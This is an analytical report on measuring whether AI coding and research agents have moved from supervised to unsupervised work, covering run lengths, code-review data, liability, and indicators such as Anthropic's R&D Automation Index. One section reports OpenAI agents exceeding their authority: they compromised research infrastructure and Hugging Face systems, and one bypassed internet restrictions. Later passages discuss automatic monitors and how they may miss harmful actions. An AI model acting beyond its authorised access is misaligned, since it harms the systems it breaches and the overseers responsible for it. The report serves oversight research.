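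The longest run in a thousand on Claude Code lasted under 25 minutes in late September 2025 and over 45 minutes in early January 2026. The increase was smooth, with no jumps when new models came out, and Anthropic takes this as a sign that users' growing trust was part of the cause. That may be right, but better models could also have produced a smooth rise, because users don't all discover what a new model can do on the day of its release. The longest runs became somewhat shorter after mid-January, while the number of users was doubling.

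Experienced users also approved Claude's actions automatically about twice as often as beginners did, which fits the idea that habit and trust limit how much people delegate. But people who had bad experiences with Claude probably gave up long before their 750th session, so the experienced users are mostly people for whom it worked well.

Some supervision has little to do with trust. People most often interrupted Claude to correct it or give it technical context it lacked (32% of interruptions). Another 17% came when Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. An engineer will interrupt an agent she trusts if it lacks information she has, such as the fact that the warehouse software reads the postcode field.

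People also had some involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks, but only 67% of actions on complex ones, such as writing a compiler. If distrust were the main reason for supervision, we would expect more involvement in complex tasks. Anthropic's explanation is that approving every step becomes impractical when there are hundreds of them.

Anthropic based its claim of a "deployment overhang" partly on the difference between METR's five-hour time horizon for Claude Opus 4.5 and the much shorter runs in Claude Code. But as Anthropic acknowledges, METR's figure is how long the task would take a person. If Claude works five times as fast as a person, a five-hour task takes it an hour, which isn't much longer than the longest runs. Claude would also fail at tasks of that length half the time. So the most ambitious users may already have been close to the limit of what the model could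 do. Most turns were far shorter, but many requests are small.

Anthropic's staff are a better test because the study also tracked their success rate. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, and their interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Anthropic counts this as further evidence of an overhang, but it looks at least as much like staff intervened less because the agent needed less help.

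A product change can also reduce supervision, even if the agent is no more capable and users are no more trusting. By default, Claude Code asks before every action, so users can't start a large job and walk away. Some developers switch off all the checks, which is dangerous. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes a compromise in which an AI classifier reviews each action before it runs and looks for destructive ones, such as deleting large numbers of files, so the user no longer has to approve routine steps.

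### What OpenAI's researchers do with their agents

OpenAI's research staff have few reasons to hold back from delegating work to AI agents. Their employer makes the agents, and they can get help from the people who built them. If reluctance slows delegation elsewhere, their experience shows what might happen without it.

| Agent use in OpenAI's research organisation | Earlier in 2026 | October 2026 |
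|---|---|---|
| Agent workdays per researcher per day | 0.5 in May | 5.7 |
| Median researcher's daily use, at list prices | Over $600 in mid-August, $1,500 in September | $2,400 |
| Daily use at the 90th percentile | Over $7,000 in mid-August, $11,000 in September | $23,000 |

*ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* defines an agent workday as eight hours of continuous running. By mid-October, more than two-thirds of researchers were running at least four agents at once at peak times, and over 10% were running at least 16.

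Agents' running time grew elevenfold in five months, while their success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks only doubled in seven months. Researchers may have been using agents less than they could have, then started to use them more fully. Or a modest improvement may have made agents worth using on many more tasks, as it did for Karpathy. Agents' running time also overstates how much useful work they do.

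Each researcher's agents run for 5.7 workdays, or about 46 hours, every day. Someone who watched them for eight hours would see only about a sixth of the work, so researchers have to check the results instead. Some researchers described their agents' output as "AI slop" that needs close review before anyone scales it up, according to Infobae.

OpenAI's researchers still value the agents highly. When OpenAI asked what they would give up to keep the agents for three months, the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount and, in a separate question, 30% of their team's computing power. These trades were hypothetical, but the answers leave little doubt that the researchers are willing to delegate.

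Anthropic reports that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, meaning that it could do most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. None of the tasks Anthropic measured ran fully autonomously.

Researchers at both companies delegate a great deal of work to agents but keep checking it, which is strong evidence that reliability limits unsupervised research. At OpenAI, agents still failed or needed help on more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks, so those tasks would need checking even if researchers trusted the agents more.

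### When reviewers can't keep up

Outside the AI companies, the most detailed evidence comes from a mid-sized software company that allowed its engineers unlimited use of AI coding tools. In June 2025 its chief technology officer gave them a year to double their completed pull requests, which are sets of code changes submitted for approval. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at the company from January 2024 to April 2026.

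The company reached its target in the tenth month. The average developer went from 21 pull requests a month to 44, and by the end the company was labelling about 90% of pull requests as written by AI. The median pull request also grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers didn't raise their numbers by splitting work into smaller pieces. He et al. compared each developer with coworkers in the same months and attribute a more cautious 1.46-fold increase to AI.

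The increase also came slowly. Output rose by only about 12% when a developer started using AI, and doubled after roughly nine months of use. If capability were the only limit, most of the gain should have come at once. But the models were improving during those months, and He and colleagues couldn't separate the effect of better models from that of more practice.

The number of reviewers grew more slowly than the number of changes, and the company filled the gap with AI review:

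| Code review at the company | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Total pull requests | 1 (baseline) | 3.1 times as many |
| Developers acting as reviewers | 1 (baseline) | 1.5 times as many |
| Pull requests that a human reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests on which a human reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests that an AI tool reviewed | About 19% | About 84% |

The share of changes that no human reviewed rose from 11% to 32%. Because the total number of changes also tripled, the number of unreviewed changes grew about ninefold. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved about twice as many without comment as before.

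The engineers at this company had more code than they could read, which none of the three explanations predicts. Nobody there had shown that the agents were reliable enough to work unchecked, and there is no sign that the engineers had come to trust them. When checking is scarce, each review holds up the other changes in the queue, and that delay adds to the cost of the engineer's time. If the delay raised the cost of a review from $30 to $60, then by the earlier *c*/*L* rule the company could stop reviewing at 98% reliability instead of 99%, even though its agent was no better.

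The company may have been right to relax, since He and colleagues find no sign of a sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that undid earlier work didn't rise, and developers were no more likely to fix a bug soon after an AI-written change than to add a feature. But these measures would miss a security hole that nobody had found yet, or code that will be hard to change in two years. The researchers also studied only one company, an enthusiastic one that they treat as close to a best case for AI.

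Evidence from open-source projects is mixed on whether people review AI-assisted code less often. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers public code from 224 organisations, most of them AI developers. A person other than the author reviewed about 80% of changes with no trace of AI. The rate was typically eight percentage points lower for changes with traces of AI, but the gap disappeared when the analysis was weighted by contributor, so a few prolific people may account for it.

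Among contributors the paper calls "fleet operators", the review rate fell below 30%. Their rate was already only about 50% in early 2024, before coding agents were in use, so part of the difference can't be due to agents.

*On Autopilot?* (2026) finds that most open-source changes people made with AI closed without explicit review. Newcomers' AI-assisted changes got through faster and with less scrutiny than those of core members, the reverse of the pattern without AI. The paper suggests that the newcomers were mainly picking easy tasks. If so, maintainers were relaxing their checks where a mistake would do little harm.

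Engineers disagree about whether to resist this trend. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) describes one camp that sees human review as the obstacle to AI's promised productivity gains, and another that wants people involved in every review. The software company StrongDM takes the first position to its extreme and instructs its agents that code "must not be reviewed by humans". Companies with access to much the same models have chosen opposite policies, which is hard to explain by capability alone.

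AI reviewers may not solve the problem either. In the survey reported in *Level Up!*, developers said AI review improved speed and quality, but those who used it found it no easier to keep up with the volume of changes. They also worried about relying on it too much. A reviewing model may have the same weaknesses as the model that wrote the code, and so miss its mistakes.

### More code, few more releases

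In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub and combined their public work with records of their AI use. Autocomplete raised the number of commits, the individual changes that developers save to a project, by 40%. Adding interactive agents brought the increase to 140%, and adding autonomous agents brought it to 180%.

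Much less of this reached users. According to MIT Sloan, developers with AI tools started about 50% more projects and made 30% more releases than developers without them. In four app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose moderately, but people didn't use apps any more than before.

Demirer and colleagues blame human bottlenecks. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which means that extra AI effort is a poor replacement for missing human effort. A standard production formula shows how strong a limit this is. If AI effort *A* and human effort *H* both start at 1 and, as a simplification, count equally, then:

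output = (½ × *A*^(−3) + ½ × *H*^(−3))^(−1/3)

The exponent −3 is 1 − 1/0.25. Raising *A* by 180%, to 2.8, increases output by 24%, fairly close to the 30% rise in releases. Raising *A* without limit increases output by only 26%. Under these assumptions, even a perfect coding agent would add little further output unless people also did more or delegated some of what they still do themselves.

Reluctance to delegate is only one possible reason for the bottleneck. Agents may also be bad at deciding what to build, testing it with customers and persuading people to use it. The result suggests that the amount of code agents write is a poor guide to the pace of unsupervised work, but we can't tell from it whether people still do these other jobs because agents can't or because nobody has let agents try.

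### Who pays for a mistake?

Few of the IT leaders in Gartner's 2025 survey were considering agents without human oversight. That was reasonable, given how often agents failed. But even after agents become reliable enough to work unsupervised, people might keep checking them if they are liable and would have to pay for a failure.

Suppose the shop's engineers also maintain payment pages for other shops. If their contracts make them pay for lost orders, a bad fix costs them $3,000, and they should review every change until the agent's success rate passes 99%. If their customers bear the loss, the engineers save $30 by skipping a review and lose almost nothing when the fix is bad, so they may stop reviewing too early. If a court would treat an unreviewed change as negligence and award much larger damages, they should keep reviewing longer.

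Insurance could make an uncertain loss bearable, but the insurer has to estimate how often the agent fails. If the shop ships 1,000 fixes a year and its agent succeeds 99.5% of the time, five fixes fail, at a total cost of $15,000. Reviewing everything costs $30,000, so the shop would save money by stopping. But an insurer that can't rule out a 2% failure rate might charge for 20 failures, or $60,000, which is twice the cost of review. The shop would then have reason to keep reviewing even though the agent is good enough, because nobody can prove its failure rate at a reasonable price.

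An insurer would also worry about many customers claiming at once. A thousand shops that use the same model could all ship the same bad fix on the same morning, whereas human employees at those shops make different mistakes on different days. The premium would have to cover these simultaneous claims as well as the claims in an average year.

Evidence of reliability costs the least to gather in software. Anthropic expects trust to grow more slowly in law, medicine and finance, where checking an answer can take as much expertise as producing it. If a lawyer charges $500 to check a contract, showing that an agent is more than 99% reliable would mean checking about 300 contracts and finding no errors, at a cost of $150,000, compared with $9,000 for the shop's fixes. That expense tempts firms to skip the checks, which keeps them from learning how reliable their agents are.

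### What OpenAI did after its agents exceeded their authority

In July 2026 OpenAI discovered that its agents had gone far beyond what they were authorised to do. They had compromised part of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI shut down the service its agents used during training, then restored it with much tighter restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release.

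More restrictions followed on 7 August, when OpenAI found early evidence that its Astra model might have reached the company's critical threshold for cyber capabilities. These restrictions were imposed because the model was becoming more capable, as the restraint explanation predicts. A more capable agent may fail less often, but it can do more damage when it does, so *L* in the *c*/*L* rule also rises.

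OpenAI's computing figures show that the restraint was narrow. In the week after the August restrictions, the processors assigned to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. Researchers moved most of that capacity to other models, which offset about 85% of the fall and implies that the total fell by only about 2%. The median researcher's daily use of agents roughly quadrupled between mid-August and October.

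OpenAI acted again in September, pausing training and other tool use for its most capable models after an agent bypassed its internet restrictions, according to Press Trust of India. Reuters reported that OpenAI had also shelved a public release of GPT-6.1 Astra planned for October, because the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. The company released GPT-6.2 Astra on 18 November.

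These were real sacrifices for a company racing its competitors, but they delayed agents by only weeks or months. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has gone further and called for both a voluntary slowdown by AI companies and mandatory safety rules. An industry-wide rule could delay agents for much longer than one company's pause, and it would make it harder to move the work to another model or developer.

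One agent's serious failure can also lead a company to restrict other agents. If an employee deletes a database, her manager can remove only her access. But copies of the same model share its weaknesses, so a company has reason to restrict them all. California similarly barred all of Waymo's cars from freeways after three of them drove into a construction zone.

That would be hardest on companies that had already cut back on human review. To return to reviewing 89% of its changes in April 2026, the company in He and colleagues' study would have needed its reviewers to cover 31% more changes than they did. Each reviewer was already handling twice as many changes as before.

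### Different limits for different work

| Type of work | What mainly limits unsupervised agents now | What would loosen the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Routine coding with good tests | The supply of reviewers, and each company's policy | Better automatic checks, or simply more code than people can read |
| AI research | Reliability | Fewer mistakes in work that looks finished |
| Office work done by looking at a screen and clicking | Capability | Models that interpret images better |
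| Law, medicine and finance | The cost of showing that an agent is reliable, and liability for mistakes | Shared records of failures, and clear rules about who pays |
| Work that needs the most capable models | Reliability, and sometimes deliberate restraint | Evidence that the models stay within their authorised scope |

The table describes late 2026, and some rows are more certain than others. There is good evidence about coding and research at OpenAI. The row on law, medicine and finance relies mostly on reasoning about costs, and courts or insurers could quickly change the situation in those fields. Office work on a screen may become more like coding once agents can do it, because companies would then have to decide what to check.

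Forecasts based on reliability could therefore be too late or too early. Software companies may let agents ship code before the agents are reliable enough to justify it, because their reviewers have run out of time. A hospital may keep checking an agent for years after the agent becomes more accurate than the staff checking it. Anthropic found that only 0.8% of agents' actions, such as sending an email to a customer, appeared irreversible. Most delegation so far has involved work that could be undone, so it is weak evidence about when people will let agents take irreversible actions.

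## What would show that agents have moved from supervised to unsupervised work?

A company can gradually stop checking its agents' work by approving a few more changes unread each month. The work may become unsupervised without anyone noticing, so forecasters need signposts, which are observations named in advance that would show that agents have moved from one autonomy level to the next.

### The empty driver's seat

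For driverless cars, the best sign of unsupervised operation was the removal of the safety driver, the employee who sat in the car ready to take over. In 2019, Rodney Brooks made this part of his test for an autonomous taxi, so no company could choose the test after seeing its own results. Anyone on the pavement could check by looking through the car window. Faking it was risky, because a company that removed the driver too early would have crashes on public roads. Unlike a good simulator score, removing the driver was also a change in how the company ran its taxis.

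Most of the popular evidence about agents lacks at least one of these qualities. CORE-Bench, for example, tests whether an AI system can rerun the code behind a published paper and get the same results. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that success rates rose from about 20% in 2024 to nearly the maximum fifteen months later. But a company could use the same models and still check everything they did. Public code is more direct evidence of how agents are used, and anyone can count it. Claude Code accounts for 4.5% of all public commits on GitHub, or 2.6 million a week, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. That count doesn't measure how many of the commits a person read.

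### Seven candidates

No available indicator of unsupervised work by agents is as good as the empty driver's seat is for self-driving cars. The thresholds in this table are judgement calls, and a forecaster could reasonably choose different ones.

| Indicator | Who publishes it | Latest reading | Threshold for a change of level | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interventions per task | OpenAI, for its own researchers | 35% of 4–8 hour tasks succeeded without one in October 2026 | 99% for one type of task, confirmed by a random audit | People may have stopped looking |
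| Output that takes effect without human review | He and colleagues, for one software company | 32% of code changes in April 2026 | Over half of the changes that could do serious harm, for a year, with no rise in failures | Trivial changes inflate the share, and unread approvals count as review |
| Agents per supervisor | OpenAI | Over two-thirds of researchers ran at least 4 at peak times in October 2026; over 10% ran at least 16 | More agents than one person could check, on an ordinary day | Peaks are higher than averages, and one request can start many agents |
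| Length of unattended runs on consequential work | Anthropic, for all Claude Code work | Over 45 minutes for the longest one in a thousand, January 2026 | A full working day, with results that take effect unread | A stuck agent runs for a long time, and a faster one finishes sooner |
| Liability and insurance price | Mostly private contracts | No comparable public figure | Insuring an unreviewed task costs less than reviewing it | Policies can exclude or cap the worst losses |
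| Staffing of the checking role | He and colleagues, for the same company | 1.5 times as many reviewers for 3.1 times as many changes | Fewer checkers for a year while agents do more work, with no rise in failures | Checking may have moved to contractors, or stopped |
| Work continues when people are absent | Nobody measures it; Ajeya Cotra has given an opinion | Not yet, for AI research | Months of useful progress on a project that no person touches | Agents may be working through tasks that people left for them |

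The best of these measures is probably the share of unreviewed work among output that would cause harm if it were wrong, because this comes closest to the definition of unsupervised work. Including harmless changes could make the share misleading. If the shop lets its agent correct 90 typos unread but reviews all 10 changes to the payment page, 90% of the agent's changes go unreviewed even though the shop has handed over nothing important.

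The number of agents per supervisor is informative only if we also know how long their work takes to check. If an agent runs for an hour to produce something that takes 15 minutes to review, one person who does nothing else can keep up with four agents. If she runs 16 all day, she can check at most a quarter of their work.

OpenAI's figures can't show that its researchers have passed that point. In September OpenAI explained that it was counting each person's daily peak number of agents, including subagents (agents started by other agents). A researcher who makes one request that splits into 16 parts therefore counts as running 16 agents, even if she reads the single combined answer carefully.

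An insurance price would be especially useful evidence because the insurer loses money if it sets the price too low. The price also gives a rough upper limit on how often the insurer expects the agent to fail. If a policy costs $15 per fix and covers the full $3,000 loss from a bad one, the insurer must expect fewer than 0.5% of fixes to fail (15 / 3,000), or it would lose money on average. The policy would also cost less than the engineer's $30 review. But if the policy pays at most $500 per failure, the insurer could charge the same price with a failure rate of up to 3%, and the shop would bear most of the loss from each failure.

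Staffing figures can also mislead. At OpenAI, documented work on safety and alignment rose 77% between January and September 2026. TechRadar reports that the company attributed the increase to hiring and to existing staff turning to safety work. Some of these people presumably monitor agents, but others do research, so the figure doesn't show how many people check agents' work. Safety work also grew much more slowly than the running time of the agents these staff might have to check.

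### Anthropic's R&D Automation Index

The Anthropic R&D Automation Index comes closest to a regular measure of autonomy inside an AI company. Anthropic published this prototype in September 2026 to estimate how much of its AI research and development Claude does, and at what level. The index uses Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0 to AL5. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the levels below, illustrated with the shop's postcode bug. AL1 and AL2 cover smaller amounts of help.

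| Level | What the AI does | With the postcode bug |
|---|---|---|
| AL0 | Nothing | The engineer fixes it by hand |
| AL3, "collaborates" | Large parts of a task, under close human direction | She tells the agent which files to change, and directs it as it goes |
| AL4, "leads" | Most of a task from a high-level prompt, while a person supervises | She asks for a fix and supervises the agent while it makes one |
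| AL5 | Identifies the problem, then develops, tests and deploys a solution with no person involved | The agent notices that customers are giving up at the payment page, and ships a fix |

Claude led less than 1% of Anthropic's AI R&D work in February and 26% in August. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, so Claude was collaborating on roughly two-thirds. Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* quotes Anthropic's statement that Claude was "not operating fully autonomously for any measured subset" of the work, so none of it was at AL5. Anthropic plans to update the index regularly, but the August figures still seem to be the latest.

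A rise from under 1% to 26% in six months is very fast, but all of that work was supervised. AL4 includes a supervisor by definition, so Claude could lead all of Anthropic's research at that level without any of it becoming unsupervised. The first reading above zero at AL5 would be a sign of unsupervised work.

Even that could come too late, because companies will probably let agents ship assigned work unreviewed long before they let agents choose their own work. Suppose the engineer assigns the postcode bug to the agent, and it ships the fix without anyone reading it. The work is unsupervised, so it isn't AL4, but a person chose the problem, so it isn't quite AL5 either. Anthropic could solve this by also publishing the share of work that nobody reviewed.

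The index also depends on ratings that Anthropic's own models produced from Slack messages and other internal records. These ratings might overstate Claude's contribution, for example if an engineer wrote "Claude fixed it" and left out the hour she spent explaining the problem.

February's index was below 1%, so the raters can't have wrongly credited Claude with leading 10% of the tasks it didn't lead. That many mistakes would have put the index at 10% or higher. This gives some reassurance about August's reading, provided Anthropic rated both months in the same way. But perhaps few tasks in February were close to the line between collaborating and leading. If many were close by August, the same raters could have made far more mistakes.

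Anthropic suggests that a third party could validate such an index. If outsiders rated 400 randomly chosen tasks, they could estimate a share of 26% to within about four percentage points. They would also learn how often people disagree about what counts as "leading".

### AI research without researchers

Cotra's adequacy milestone is a much more demanding sign. AI research reaches it when AI can make some progress by itself, however slowly. In her post on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra observes that removing all the people from any major part of the economy has always reduced its output to zero. Tractors and combine harvesters raise farm yields enormously, but they would stand idle without farm workers.

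We therefore can't infer how close agents are to adequacy from how much they help. Cotra thinks farm yields would probably fall by well over 90% without modern machines, yet the machines are still nowhere near farming alone. Similarly, even if Anthropic's staff are right that AI makes them 12 times as productive, research could still stop if they all left.

Cotra expected unsupervised teams of agents to get "catastrophically stuck" and progress to halt within weeks. But she wasn't certain, because agents can already run for a long time, start other agents and leave notes for them, and tens of thousands of them writing terrible code might eventually make a little progress. She expected adequacy within a couple of years and parity, when losing the AI would hurt more than losing the people, perhaps a couple of years after that. She expected supremacy, when people would only slow the work down,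 within another year.

METR's November findings at Anthropic fit her view. In a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat, Sam McCandlish said METR had concluded that AI couldn't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. The Indian Express adds that METR saw "some signs that fully autonomous contributions will play a larger role soon".

A company could test this on one project, since none will send all its researchers home to find out. It could forbid its staff to touch the project for two months, with people ready to shut it down if something dangerous happened. A holiday week would be too short, because Cotra estimates that agents might take weeks to get stuck. The change in the agents' weekly output would matter more than the total. If they completed 50 useful experiments in the first week and three in the eighth, they were probably using up ideas that people had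 left behind. If they were still completing 50 in the eighth week, and the experiments were still worth running, that project would have reached adequacy.

Most unsupervised work requires far less than this. The shop can let its agent ship fixes without anyone reading them, even though the shop would go out of business if all its employees disappeared.

### Why fewer interventions can be bad news

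Interventions fall when an agent makes fewer mistakes or when people miss more of them. Suppose the shop's agent makes 10 mistakes in every 100 fixes, and a careful engineer catches nine. A year later the agent is no better, but she has grown used to approving its work and catches only three. Interventions have fallen by two-thirds, while bad fixes that reach customers have risen from one to seven in every 100.

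The shop can tell the difference by planting known mistakes among the fixes she reviews. If she catches three in ten planted mistakes and three real ones per 100 fixes, the agent's real error rate is about 3 / 0.3, or 10 per 100. This assumes that planted mistakes are as hard to spot as real ones. The shop would also need to plant a fair number of mistakes, since even with 50, the estimate of her catch rate would be uncertain by about 13 percentage points either way.

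Automatic monitors create the same problem on a larger scale. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's main internal platform. Mint reports that software checked all of their actions before they ran and blocked about one in 47,000. With more than a billion decisions that month, it blocked at least 21,000 actions. The low rate could mean that the agents behaved well or that the monitor missed actions it should have blocked. A second system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automatic review, and people saw about 50 of the most serious cases.

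If 30,000 agents run around the clock, they work about five million hours a week, so people saw roughly one such case for every 100,000 hours of agent work. Human safety reviewers could have checked hardly any of the agents' individual actions. The work wasn't necessarily unsupervised, though, because researchers also see what their agents produce.

Hidden staff make supervised work look unsupervised. A car with an empty driver's seat may still have a remote worker telling it what to do. A company that sells a "fully autonomous" bookkeeping agent could pay contractors to correct the accounts before customers see them. If 50 contractors correct the work of 100 agents and everyone works the same hours, each hour of agent work takes 30 minutes of human work.

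A better measure would count all the human time spent on each task, including time spent by the seller's staff and contractors. It should also distinguish help that the agent asks for from constant monitoring. A bookkeeping agent that asks one question a month is working mostly alone. If a contractor checks every entry, the agent is still supervised, even if the contractor rarely changes anything.

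### What outside evaluators would need to see

Staff opinions aren't enough to show that agents have moved to unsupervised work. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. Part of the case rested on a survey about how staff used the models. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size, framing and coarse questions, and because METR had previously found it hard to get calibrated answers to similar surveys. It also objected that Anthropic's argument didn't account for the possibility that AI could speed up research a lot before fully automating it.

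Evaluators would do better with a company's own records. They should choose tasks at random themselves, including tasks the company's classifier marked as uncertain, and check whether the results were correct. To show 99% reliability, they would need about 300 results that took effect without anyone reading them, with no failures among them. They would need logs of who approved each result and how long it was open on the reviewer's screen, since a 500-line change approved after 20 seconds is effectively unreviewed. They would also need the agents' permission settings, a list of incidents, and staffing records that include contractors.

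Few outsiders get to see evidence that would show whether agents are working unsupervised. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, from a research centre at Georgetown University, finds that evidence on automated AI research comes almost entirely from "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies". Outside access may improve. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, reports that Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to its employees'. OpenAI has argued that the law should require AI companies to publicly track their progress toward self-improving AI.

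Access helps the public only if evaluators can publish what they find. After Anthropic made redactions, METR published a table of the evidence it could and couldn't discuss, but some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they hid. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam calls Anthropic's secrecy "irresponsible" and wants AI companies to compete on transparency, as he thinks OpenAI and Google have begun to do.

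Anthropic's worry about helping competitors is reasonable for training methods, but it is a weak reason to hide figures on supervision. A competitor who learned that Anthropic left 40% of its code changes unread (an invented figure) would be no closer to building a better model. OpenAI already publishes how often its agents need help.

Companies and evaluators could agree before an assessment begins on which supervision figures they will publish, whatever the results. Otherwise a company can publish how many agents its staff run without disclosing how much of the agents' work anyone reads. Embedded evaluators would also see only the AI companies, whose staff know the agents best. Finding out whether a bank or hospital has stopped checking its agents would require auditing that institution.
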